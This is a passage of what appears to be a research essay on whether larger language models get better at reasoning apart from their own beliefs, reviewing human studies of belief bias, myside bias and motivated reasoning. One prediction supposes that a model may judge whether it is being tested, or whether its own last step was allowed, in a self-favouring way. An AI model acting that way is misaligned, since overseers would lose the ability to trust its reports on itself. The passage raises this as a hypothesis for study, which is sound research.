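# Does Scale Help Language Models Reason Apart From Their Own Beliefs?

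## What it means to reason apart from one's beliefs

Cognitive decoupling means setting aside what one believes in order to reason from given premises or evidence. A juror does it when she weighs a case without considering a confession that the judge has excluded. For about a century, psychologists have studied how well people do this, often by showing them arguments whose conclusions they already think are true or false and asking whether those conclusions follow from the premises.

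Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to reason apart from their beliefs. They learn from enormous amounts of text and absorb much of what its writers took to be true. But a user may ask what follows from a false premise, or from a study that contradicts what the model absorbed. Developers have made these models more capable largely by scaling them up. It is unsettled whether scale also makes them better at decoupling, and the evidence from humans is mixed. More intelligent people show smaller belief effects on logic problems, but hardly less bias toward their own side of an argument.

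If decoupling is one general skill that grows with capability, the bias should fade by itself as models improve, and a good score on a logic test would be some evidence that a model also weighs evidence fairly when it has an opinion of its own. If models instead decouple unevenly, as humans do, a good logic score would not support that conclusion. A developer's models could reach near-perfect scores in formal logic and still judge evidence against their opinions more harshly than evidence for them. This would matter most where answers are hard to check, for instance when a model reviews a contested literature or judges whether its own last step was sound.

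### Four biases that are easy to confuse

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises by how believable the conclusion is. Suppose someone who knows that Bruno's is a good café hears that all the good cafés in town close on Mondays, that Bruno's closes on Mondays, and that Bruno's must therefore be good. He accepts the argument because he believes its conclusion, but the argument is invalid, since bad cafés may close on Mondays too. Papers on language models often call this a content effect. It can happen even when the reasoner does not care about the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes belief bias from motivated reasoning for this reason, since the people tested care little whether all roses are flowers.

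Myside bias is evaluating, producing or testing evidence in a way that favours an opinion the reasoner holds as his own. For example, a supporter of a new cycle lane reads two traffic counts, each from a single rainy Tuesday. He dismisses one because it rained that day, but only because it shows few cyclists, and he quotes the other to his neighbours.

In motivated reasoning, a wish or a reward steers the reasoner toward a conclusion, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a woman who has fallen in love with a house reads the surveyor's paragraph on damp and decides that all old houses have some, though she had no earlier belief about damp to protect. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes an experiment that separates the wish from the earlier belief. People with pro-market leanings, who tend to doubt climate change, read about geoengineering,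 a technical remedy that would make limits on emissions unnecessary. They then rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger, even though what they had read concerned only whether they would have to accept such limits if the planet was warming, not whether it was.

In research on language models, sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to think or want. A shop assistant does the same when she sees that a customer likes a coat and tells her it suits her. Sycophancy is in one respect the reverse of myside bias, because the model favors the user's belief over its own. Training a model not to drop correct answers when the user disapproves could therefore make it more likely to keep wrong ones when the user brings good evidence, and training against myside bias could make it more sycophantic.

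A single wrong answer is rarely enough to show which of these biases produced it. Researchers tell them apart by varying how believable the conclusion is, which side the reasoner is on, what the reasoner stands to gain, or which opinion the user has voiced.

### A valid argument with a false conclusion

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. For example, suppose that no rich people work hard and that some millionaires work hard. It follows that some millionaires are not rich, because a rich millionaire who worked hard would contradict the first premise. Millionaires are rich by definition, so this conclusion is false and at least one premise must be false too, but the argument is still valid.

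The same premises also seem to support a different conclusion, that some rich people are not millionaires. Almost everyone would agree with this conclusion, but it does not follow from the premises. A counterexample is an imaginary world where the only rich people are a few idle millionaires, and the other millionaires work hard but are not rich. Both premises are true in that world, yet every rich person is a millionaire. One counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough to make the argument invalid.

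Both arguments are conflict items, meaning that logic and belief lead to different answers; on congruent items, they lead to the same answer. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic equal numbers of both kinds, about police dogs, vitamin tablets, cigarettes and millionaires. Other students had rated beforehand how believable the conclusions were. In most versions, the premises were in a short passage that read like a newspaper item. Participants had to treat everything in the passage as true and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

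The design ruled out several innocent explanations. People often misread "all A are B" as "all B are A", so the premises used only "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped. The second experiment dropped the newspaper passage for some students and the request to explain their answers for others, and the pattern persisted. In the third, Evans and his co-authors rewrote the instructions to stress logical necessity and repeated the key sentence at the end. The students still accepted 67 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 6 percent of those with unbelievable ones.

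Across the three experiments, which had 120 students in total, the acceptance rates were 89, 56, 71 and 10 percent. The 1983 paper reports each experiment separately. The combined figures come from Evans's later textbook chapter, *Deductive Reasoning*, and they match the averages weighted by the number of students in each experiment.

| Type of argument | Accepted | Correct answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
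| Valid, believable (congruent) | 89% | accept | 11% |
| Valid, unbelievable (conflict) | 56% | accept | 44% |
| Invalid, believable (conflict) | 71% | reject | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable (congruent) | 10% | reject | 10% |

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* builds on the 1983 result to predict the same bias in models, but it gives a higher figure of 90 percent for the acceptance of invalid but believable arguments. That is close to the 92 percent in the first experiment, which had only 24 participants.

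Many of the students explained their answers, some by thinking aloud as they worked. Those who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion did better than those who talked only about the conclusion, but they still accepted 54 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The students also didn't divide neatly into logical and credulous people. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 also accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within the same person. In his review *In two minds*, Evans adds that a very strong instruction to reason logically reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

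### Three indices and a ceiling

Psychologists usually boil the four rates down to three numbers. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, set out the formulas, in which V and I stand for valid and invalid, B and U for believable and unbelievable:

- Logic index = VB + VU − IB − IU = 89 + 56 − 71 − 10 = 64
- Belief index = VB + IB − VU − IU = 89 + 71 − 56 − 10 = 94
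- Interaction index = VU + IB − VB − IU = 56 + 71 − 89 − 10 = 28

The logic index tracks how much more often people accept valid arguments than invalid ones. The belief index does the same for believable conclusions against unbelievable ones, and in the 1983 data it is the larger of the two. The interaction index is the difference between two belief effects: believability raised acceptance by 61 points on invalid arguments and by 33 points on valid ones. (Some papers reverse the sign and would report −28.)

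People can judge arguments more accurately without being less swayed by their beliefs. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, had 239 Argentinian undergraduates judge syllogisms either alone or in groups of three to five. The groups got more answers right, as reflected in a higher logic index. Their belief index, which is meant to measure how much belief sways answers, did not differ significantly from that of the people who worked alone, and they did somewhat worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Massolo and her co-authors read their results as partial support for the idea that discussion reduces belief bias, but the belief index provides little evidence for it.

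There is a limit to how far the two can separate, though, and it matters a great deal for testing language models. Rewrite the belief index in terms of errors. On a valid argument the acceptance rate is 100 minus the error rate, and on an invalid one it is the error rate itself. Put these into the formula and the hundreds cancel:

Belief index = (errors on VU + errors on IB) − (errors on VB + errors on IU)

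The index is the sum of the error rates on conflict items minus the sum of those on congruent items. For the 1983 students it is (44 + 71) − (11 + 10) = 94, as before. Since error rates cannot be negative, the index cannot exceed the sum of all four, which is four times the mean error rate. The students' mean error rate was 34 percent, so their index could have been as high as 136. A model that errs on 2 percent of the items cannot score above 8, even if all its mistakes follow belief.

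So a tiny belief index on an easy test shows that the model makes few mistakes. It does not show that believable conclusions have lost their pull on it. The point becomes vivid with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception that Trippas, Handley and Verde recommend in place of the raw indices. The theory supposes that each argument strikes the reasoner as more or less strong and that he says "valid" above some cut-off. Belief bias then consists in a lower cut-off for believable conclusions. In the simplest version the cut-off is

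c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of valid arguments that the reasoner accepts, F is the share of invalid ones, and z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For the pooled 1983 rates c is −0.89 with believable conclusions and 0.57 with unbelievable ones, a shift of about 1.5. Compare an imaginary model with acceptance rates of 99.9, 96, 4 and 0.1 percent, in the order of the table. Its cut-off shifts by 1.3, nearly as much as the students' did. Its belief index is 7.8, against their 94.

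These figures are rough, because pooled percentages hide the differences between people, and measuring an error rate of 0.1 percent would take thousands of items. But they indicate what a fair comparison needs. Researchers can make the test harder until the models err often enough, compare only models of similar accuracy, or look at which items the models still get wrong. Conflict items accounted for 85 percent of the students' errors and 98 percent of the imaginary model's. Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses a stricter rule, which counts a response as biased only when the person fails a conflict item and solves the congruent item paired with it, but a reasoner who fails almost nothing still gets a score near zero.

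Researchers long read the interaction index as a sign that people reason better when they dislike the conclusion. Critics replied that differences between percentages are not comparable when they start from different levels, and that a shift in the cut-off for saying "valid" could produce the pattern by itself. The 2018 meta-analysis by Trippas, Kellen and their co-authors covered 22 studies and 993 participants. It found that believability changed how willing people were to say "valid" but generally not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, although individuals differed.

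### Counting a belief once

What one believes about millionaires has no place in a verdict on validity. With evidence it is otherwise. A sensible person starts from her prior, which is what she holds likely before she sees the evidence at hand, and adjusts it. Bayes' theorem supplies the rule:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Kahan illustrates the rule with imaginary people who read a study on whether humans are the main cause of climate change. The correct likelihood ratio for the study is 3 in favour. Donny begins at odds of 2 to 1 that humans are the cause (67 percent) and ends at 6 to 1 (86 percent). Daphne begins at 1 to 2 (33 percent) and ends at 3 to 2 (60 percent). They still disagree about how certain the matter is, but neither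 has made a mistake, because each used their prior only once in the calculation.

Donny and Daphne might instead each judge the study partly by its conclusion. Donny already thinks the conclusion twice as likely as not, so he rates the study as excellent and doubles its weight from 3 to 6. Daphne doubts the conclusion, so she suspects the methods and halves the weight to 1.5. Donny now ends at 12 to 1 (92 percent) and Daphne at 3 to 4 (43 percent). Both have in effect squared their prior odds before multiplying by 3. Fair weighing would have narrowed the gap between them from 33 percentage points to 26, but this double counting widens it to 49. Anyone who started below odds of 1 to 3 and reasoned this way would end up less convinced of the hypothesis than before, even though the study favours it.

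A prior should not affect how strong the evidence is judged to be, even when the evidence points to something implausible. If a garden thermometer reads minus ten in July, one rightly concludes from one's knowledge of July that the thermometer is broken. But the likelihood ratio already allows for broken thermometers, which can read minus ten in any weather, so it is not very large. Multiplying it by the tiny prior for frost in July gives the sensible answer that it is still warm. Discounting the reading again because it is implausible would count one's knowledge of July twice.

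Kahan points out that Bayes' theorem does not rule out deriving a likelihood ratio from one's prior, because it specifies how to use the ratio but not where to get it. Doing so may even be worthwhile when the effort of checking the evidence properly would outweigh the harm from a mistake. But a person who relies on this habit cannot correct a false belief even when good contrary evidence arrives.

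He also warns against inferring bias from disagreement. Two groups can weigh the same study fairly and still end up further apart, for example because some readers already knew the study and had counted it before. Likewise, a language model that keeps its view after reading contrary evidence is not necessarily biased, since it may have had good reason for a strong prior. To show bias, an experimenter has to hold the quality of the evidence fixed, change only which side it favours, and see whether the model gives it a different weight.

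### What a model believes, and what grows

Saying that a language model believes something means that it answers fairly consistently, across different wordings, as if the thing were true. It doesn't imply that the model has inner experience. Most of these beliefs come from the training text. As a model learns to predict the next word, it stores information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This information is called parametric knowledge, and it includes both facts, such as the capital of France, and many popular errors.

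In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. This affects which opinions the model voices and how readily it gives way to a user. The last influence is the prompt, the text the model is responding to. It can supply a new fact, a false premise or the user's opinion, but it doesn't change the weights. In a syllogism about poor millionaires, the prompt conflicts with the training text. In a test of sycophancy, the user's opinion in the prompt conflicts with the answer the model would have given without it.

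Researchers use "scale" for four different quantities. Parameters are the model's weights, and a model with more of them can store more. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute to train as a large one trained on little. Length of reasoning is how much the model writes out before it answers, its chain of thought, and this can change from one question to the next while the weights stay the same. A model generation is one release in a developer's series, and the next may differ in size, training text, post-training and habits of reasoning all at once.

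All four need not have the same effect on bias. More parameters could give a model a better grasp of logic but also firmer knowledge of what is true, and so a stronger pull toward the believable answer. If the pull grew faster than the grasp of logic, larger models would do worse on conflict items. This would be inverse scaling, where performance declines as models get larger. A longer chain of thought gives a model room to check its steps, but also room to justify the answer it was going to give anyway. When a new generation shows less bias, the improvement may come entirely from post-training. A comparison within one family of models, where the developer used the same text and post-training at every size, comes closest to isolating the effect of parameters, though training compute usually still rises with size.

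## Studies of people: intelligence and belief-driven errors

To test whether more intelligent people are better at keeping their beliefs out of their reasoning, psychologists give a group a reasoning task and an intelligence or aptitude test, then usually calculate the correlation, r, between the two scores. An r of 0 means the test score doesn't help predict the task score, and an r of 1 means it predicts the task score perfectly. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so an r of .5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Since Charles Spearman's work more than a century ago, psychologists have expected almost every mental skill to correlate positively with almost every other, but the ability to keep one's own opinions out of one's reasoning seems to be an exception.

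### Syllogisms

In 1998 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published experiments in which university students judged syllogisms whose logic and believability conflicted. One example was valid but had an unbelievable conclusion: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk. Stanovich and West measured ability by total scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test that measures much the same thing as an intelligence test. Students with higher scores tended to judge more of the syllogisms correctly. The correlation was .47 among about 180 students in one experiment (roughly .35 to .58 allowing for sampling error) and .41 among about 530 in another (.34 to .48). The link is therefore moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance.

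No single task in these experiments correlated more strongly with the SAT than syllogisms did. The correlation was .24 for judging from a table of four numbers whether one thing affects another, and only −.17 for outcome bias, which means rating a decision as better because it turned out well (negative because a high score means more bias). *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the British Psychological Society, gives a usual range of .20 to .35 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks. Syllogisms are therefore among the tasks where intelligence helps most.

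However, the students' score counted correct answers on conflict items, and a student can miss one either because belief pulls her away from the right answer or because she is poor at logic. The SAT surely measures some skill at logic. Accuracy can vary separately from the pull of belief, as it did in Massolo's discussion groups, so some of the .47 may have little to do with belief.

### Opinions of one's own

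The results for myside bias look different. In a 1980s study that got little attention for years, David Perkins asked people to produce arguments on an issue. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much more weakly linked to the number of arguments they produced against their own position.

Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates to write arguments for and against a proposition on each of three issues. One proposition was that students should pay the full $12,000 annual cost of their university education, of which they paid about $3,500 and taxpayers paid the rest. On all three issues, the students wrote more arguments for their own side than against it, and more able students were no more even-handed than the others. Students in later years of university showed steadily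 less bias, even after Toplak and Stanovich controlled for ability and age. Perhaps students learn at university that a good essay deals with objections. But the study compared different students in different years, so the more one-sided ones may instead have dropped out.

A count of arguments partly measures what people have heard. Someone who wants low fees has probably heard more arguments for them, and listing those arguments is not a serious reasoning error. Other experiments avoided this problem by giving everyone the same material. Paul Klaczynski and his co-workers described flawed experiments to participants, some with results that suited the participant's opinion and some with results that didn't. People with greater verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds. But they were still harsher on the experiments with unwelcome results, to the same extent as everyone else.

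In 2008 Stanovich and West reported three experiments with over 1,200 participants in total. In the abortion task, participants first said whether abortion should be legal, in a question hidden among others. They then graded four paragraphs supposedly from students reasoning aloud. One paragraph had four arguments against abortion, one had four in favour, and the other two had two on each side. Experts had judged the arguments about equally good. *Myside bias*, an online summary, describes an opponent's bias score as her grade for the paragraph against abortion minus her grade for the one in favour, and a supporter's as the reverse. The participants showed a strong myside bias. They also preferred one-sided paragraphs to balanced ones, even when the one-sided paragraph argued against their own view. Cognitive ability did not predict either tendency.

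Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability*, used no arguments and instead looked at whether people hold convenient beliefs. Smokers, for example, were less likely than other students to acknowledge that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. If intelligence protected people from this bias, the gap between smokers and non-smokers would be smaller among more intelligent students. Across eight such comparisons, in two experiments with 1,484 students, they found very little sign of this.

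These gaps don't by themselves show that anyone weighed evidence unfairly. Someone who doubts that her smoke harms others has less reason to stop smoking, so the belief may have come before the habit. The 2007 study also didn't give people on both sides matched evidence to weigh.

Another of their experiments came much closer to that. One group of students read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. The department was considering a ban, and 78.4 percent of the students approved. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, which Germany was considering banning, and 51.4 percent approved of the ban. The statistic was real and described the Explorer. The gap of 27 points was about the same for students above and below the median in ability.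 The two versions still did not match perfectly, because the figures came from an American authority in both, and a careful reader might think they applied a little less well to German roads. That difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points.

| Task | Participants | Told to keep beliefs out? | Link with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict syllogisms | about 180; about 530 | yes | r = .47; .41 |
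| Arguments for and against (Toplak and Stanovich) | 112 | no | none found |
| Grading paragraphs and related tasks, 2008 | over 1,200 | no | none found |
| Convenient beliefs (Stanovich and West) | 1,484 | no | very little |
| German car or Ford Explorer | two groups of students | no | none found |

### Able to decouple, inclined to decouple

Stanovich attributes the contrast to the instructions. Syllogism instructions typically stress that people must accept even premises that seem false, whereas the abortion instructions asked for grades without mentioning the participants' own opinions. In Stanovich's account, to set a belief aside, a person must notice that it is interfering, be willing to do something about it, and have the mental capacity to keep it out of her reasoning while she works through the problem. Intelligence tests measure that capacity. Whether she notices and is willing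 to act depends on what Stanovich calls thinking dispositions, such as how readily she looks for evidence against her own view. When an experimenter tells people to set their beliefs aside, everyone is aware of the need to do so, and people differ mainly in capacity. Without that instruction, more intelligent people fail to use their capacity about as often as anyone else.

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. Nearly any adult can do the arithmetic, and most people who get it wrong have not checked their answer.

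Another result from the 1998 experiments supports Stanovich. Participants also evaluated informal arguments, and could do well only by following an instruction to set aside their prior beliefs. Their scores correlated .36 and .37 with the SAT, nearly as strongly as scores on the syllogisms did. So abler people can do better on ordinary arguments too, provided they know what they are supposed to do. The result isn't decisive, because a good score also required skill in judging arguments, and abler people presumably have more of that whatever the instructions. A direct test would give two groups the same task, instruct only one to set aside its opinions, and compare how strongly scores correlate with ability in each group. The results in the table come from different tasks scored in different ways, and none of them isolates the effect of the instruction.

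Stanovich thinks the design of an experiment can also serve as a warning. A student who had to judge both the German car and the Explorer would see the parallel and probably try to be consistent. A student who sees only one has nothing to compare it with, as is usually the case in everyday life. But each participant in the abortion task graded paragraphs from both sides, and ability still made no difference, so seeing both sides is apparently not enough of a warning.

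His account has more trouble explaining the findings on thinking dispositions. If people leave capacity unused because they aren't inclined to use it, then those inclined to think open-mindedly should show less myside bias. But Stanovich and West measured thinking dispositions in 2007 and found the bias relatively independent of them too. In the 2008 experiments, by contrast, the strength and content of participants' opinions did predict how biased they were.

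Stanovich has since moved toward the view that myside bias depends more on the particular belief than on the person. Someone's bias about nuclear power would then be a poor predictor of their bias about abortion, and there would be no general type of biased person for an intelligence test to identify. Stanovich and West had already speculated in 2007 that memetic theory, the idea that beliefs spread and persist because of their own properties, somewhat as genes do, might help explain the bias. A belief that comes with reasons to distrust its critics, for example, would be hard to dislodge from anyone, regardless of intelligence.

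### The skin cream and the handguns

Some researchers think intelligence makes people more biased, rather than merely failing to help, because clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The study measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning both their skill with numbers and their habit of using them carefully. Each participant then read about a study and decided what its results supported.

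Some participants saw results from a study of a new cream for skin rashes. Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* reproduces the four numbers they were shown. The participants had to work out the percentages themselves.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

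As an explanation from McGill University points out, 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not. The right comparison is therefore between the shares that got better, and by that measure the patients who went without the cream did better. Two shortcuts make the cream seem to work. One is to look only at the top row, where 223 is far more than 75. The other is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did. Kahan and his co-authors chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. Other participants saw the two column headings swapped, so that the shortcuts suggested the cream was harmful when the correct reading was that it helped.

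The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The column headings were now "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime", again in either order, and the numbers counted cities. Suppose that a Democrat who favours such bans sees 223 under "decrease in crime" for the cities with a ban. At first glance the ban seems to work, so she accepts that answer, which is wrong. With the headings swapped, bans seem to increase crime. This bothers her, so she works out the shares and answers correctly. A Republican would get the first table right and the second wrong.

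Most participants (59 percent) chose the wrong answer. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream table, and politics made no difference there. About three quarters of the most numerate tenth read that table correctly, but only 57 percent of the most numerate read the handgun table correctly. Kahan and his co-authors estimated that partisans were more likely to read the handgun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when the wrong one did. The gap was 25 percentage points for people who had solved three of the numeracy problems and 45 points for those who had solved seven.

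Numeracy helped participants a good deal when the correct answer about guns suited their politics and very little when it didn't, so the gap widened. Headlines like Big Think's overstate this result, because the more numerate participants did not reason worse about guns.

How much the gap widens is also uncertain. The two gaps differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the difference could be as small as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample solved seven or more of the numeracy problems, which works out to fewer than 30 people for each version of the table.

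Most attempts to replicate the result have failed. While testing a way to reduce the bias, Ballarini and Sloman reported early on that they did not find the effect. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's own site, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication and used it as an example of how replication can go wrong. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, did not reproduce the effect of numeracy either. The guest post's objection is harder to make against this study because the researchers used a large sample and registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from picking a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

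*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) lists three more research teams that looked for such effects and did not find them. It also cites a 2023 study by Stagnaro and co-workers, which took complaints about earlier replications into account and still found no effect. A few other studies did find such effects, so the question isn't quite settled. Surveys also show that Americans who know more science are often further apart on climate change. But people who follow a dispute closely will have heard more of their own side's arguments, which could drive them apart even if they read a given table fairly.

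Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a different problem, which would remain even if the effect replicated perfectly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of political loyalty from that of prior beliefs about gun laws, because Democrats and Republicans differ in both. When the experimenter swaps the column headings, a welcome result becomes unwelcome, but it also becomes one that the reader has reason to find implausible. A Democrat may recheck the arithmetic because the answer threatens her standing among her friends, or because it conflicts with everything she has read about guns, in which case rechecking is sensible.

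Glüer-Pagin and Spectre find a further problem in the explanation itself. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit one's group, but the numerate partisan in his account of the handgun experiment doesn't do this. She reads the table carefully and correctly when the quick answer is unwelcome, and accepts the quick answer when it is welcome. Her politics affect whether she reasons, but the reasoning she does is sound. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason without motivated reasoning. People who reason this way still end up with lopsided beliefs, because the mistakes they miss all favor their own side. The remedy would be to get them to check welcome answers too, which is easier to ask of them than to stop twisting the evidence.

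So the evidence does not support the general claim that smarter people are more biased. The failed replications remove the main reason to think that greater ability increases bias, but they don't show that it reduces bias.

### Testing the zero

A correlation near zero can mean that two things are unrelated, or that the researchers measured them badly. Most of the myside studies used university students, who differ less in ability than people in general do, and a narrow range of ability shrinks correlations. Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

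corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the spread of ability in the whole population divided by its spread in the sample. If u were 1.5, the syllogism correlation of .47 would rise to .62. An observed correlation of .05 would rise only to about .07, and a correlation of zero would stay zero. A narrow range of ability therefore can't explain the whole contrast, especially since the syllogism results also came from university students.

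The correction assumes that ability matters equally at every level, so it would miss a bias that shrinks as ability rises from low to average and then levels off. Kahan's sample is useful here because it was a cross-section of adults, with "some college" as the average education. The partisan gap was no smaller among its numerate participants either.

Unreliable scores are a more serious worry. The abortion task measures each person's bias by subtracting one grade from another, and a difference between two noisy numbers is noisier than either of them. If the two grades vary about equally, then

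reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the grades − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose that each grade has a reliability of .6, where 1 would mean no random error, and that the two grades correlate at .4 because some people mark generously. The bias score would have a reliability of only .33. If the true correlation between ability and bias were .4, researchers using an ability test with a reliability of .9 would observe .4 × √(.33 × .9), or about .22. In a sample of 400, where the margin of error is about .10, they would detect that correlation but could easily miss a true correlation of .15, which would shrink to .08. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the 2008 result rules out a strong protective effect, though not a weak one.

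The car experiment does not have this problem because it did not give each person a bias score. Stanovich and West compared two groups' average answers, separately among more able and less able students. Random noise in the answers makes such a comparison less precise, but it does not shrink the gap between the averages.

Rational thinking can correlate much more strongly with intelligence when it is measured with several tasks instead of one. Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people several tests each of intelligence, working memory and control of attention, along with four tests of rational thinking. They estimated latent variables, which capture what a set of tests has in common and leave out most of the random error in each test. The latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated at .54, well above the usual figures for single tasks. In one experiment that Stanovich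 and West reported in 1998, the combined score on seven tasks correlated .55 with the SAT, although no single task exceeded .41.

Burgoyne's team can't say whether a correlation between intelligence and myside bias would appear in the same way, because none of their four tests measured myside bias. Two tests measured neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with), one measured the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone), and one asked participants to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. None used syllogisms. Giving the same people several myside tasks on unrelated topics would answer much of the question. If Stanovich's later view is right, the tasks would have little in common, so there would be hardly any latent variable to correlate with intelligence.

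Researchers scored the two biases differently, which weakens the comparison with syllogisms. For syllogisms they counted correct answers, while for myside bias they usually took the difference between scores for two sides. If Klaczynski had reported only how well people criticised the experiments they disliked, or only the ones they liked, verbal ability would have seemed to help. That apparent benefit disappeared when he compared the two. Scoring the syllogisms by the belief index might likewise shrink the .47. Intelligence would then seem to protect less against belief bias than the textbook contrast suggests, though it still wouldn't seem to protect against myside bias.

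### Whether myside bias is a mistake

An opponent of abortion may hold her view because arguments like those in the paragraph against it once convinced her. If so, she would naturally grade them higher, and calling this a bias reverses cause and effect. The experts' judgment that the arguments were about equal partly answers this objection, but only for someone who trusts the experts to be neutral about abortion. The objection is weaker for the two cars, where the statistic was identical and few students can have had a considered view on German vehicle safety policy.

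Stanovich and West borrowed from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky the idea that people who understand a problem better should be more likely to accept the correct principle for solving it. If abler students give the textbook answer more often, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Abler students do so on syllogisms, but they are no closer than other students to the supposed ideal of avoiding myside bias. A critic could therefore use Stanovich and West's own reasoning to conclude that the ideal is wrong.

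Stanovich and West have a reply, because they also treat such correlations as evidence of what people are capable of. A strong correlation suggests that less able people fail because the task is beyond them, so they are not to blame. If the correlation is zero, ability does not seem to be the obstacle, and the failure is harder to excuse. A zero correlation can therefore count against either the standard or the students, depending on which one trusts more. Trusting the standard seems safer here, because the argument against counting a prior twice comes from the mathematics of evidence and does not depend on how many intelligent people follow it.

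Kahan and his co-authors defend the bias on practical grounds. An ordinary citizen's mistaken beliefs about climate change do her no harm, since her vote and purchases are too small to affect the climate. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust, or even work. She can therefore benefit from believing what they believe, although everyone is worse off when everyone does this. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that a belief can be useful without being reasonable on the evidence, and that beliefs held for this reason may not even be useful. During the pandemic, scepticism about Covid vaccines became a mark of membership in some conservative groups in the United States, and people who went unvaccinated out of loyalty to their group risked their lives.

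## What the human pattern predicts for models

If language models are like people, making them larger should reduce their belief-driven errors on logic problems but hardly reduce their bias toward their own side. "Larger" here means more parameters, with the training text and post-training kept as similar as possible. The human pattern suggests four predictions, and each could turn out to be wrong:

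1. When a task tells the model to judge logic alone, larger models show less belief bias. This is false if believable conclusions sway larger models as much as smaller ones, on problems hard enough that even the largest still makes plenty of mistakes.
2. When nothing tells the model to set its beliefs aside, belief bias shrinks less with size. This is false if it shrinks just as fast without the instruction as with it.
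3. Size does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own opinions, or toward a course of action it has already chosen. This is false if that bias shrinks with size about as fast as belief bias does on logic tests.
4. Questions about the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a test or whether its last step was allowed, behave like questions on which it has an opinion. This is false if larger models become fairer about themselves as quickly as they become better at ignoring belief in syllogisms.

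A rising score on conflict syllogisms would not confirm the prediction about logic tasks, because the increase could come from better logic alone, as with Stanovich and West's students.

The prediction about missing instructions comes from Stanovich's view that people must notice a belief interfering before they can use their ability to set it aside. The British Psychological Society article gives more evidence for this. When each participant sees only one version of a problem, several classic biases are largely independent of intelligence. One is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift toward an arbitrary number one has just seen. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard also wrongly answered that the ball costs ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

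Models are easier to test on this than people. A researcher can give a model the same problem in two separate conversations, with the instruction in only one, and the first won't influence the second. The problem needs a right answer that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. If the model is told only to judge whether an argument is good, it may reasonably count a false conclusion against the argument. The problem about the German car and the Ford Explorer would work better, because the same crash statistic should lead to much the same verdict on both cars.

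A researcher could test a model for myside bias, a bias toward its own opinions, by finding out its opinion and then showing it the same study with results that either support or contradict that opinion. There is some reason to expect that scale won't reduce this bias. If it depends more on the belief than on the person, as Stanovich now thinks, models may learn the bias along with the belief, because their training text also contains the usual defenses of that belief. But Kahan explains the human bias by the risk of losing friends after changing one's mind, which models don't face. The prediction could therefore fail for models even though the finding holds for people.

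Training might help models reason apart from their beliefs even if size doesn't. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, Stanovich told Visser that people can reduce overconfidence, confirmation bias and self-serving biases by practicing telling themselves to "think of the opposite", and that this strategy takes little mental capacity. If something similar works for models, a developer could teach it to a small one.

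### Why questions about itself may be hard for a model

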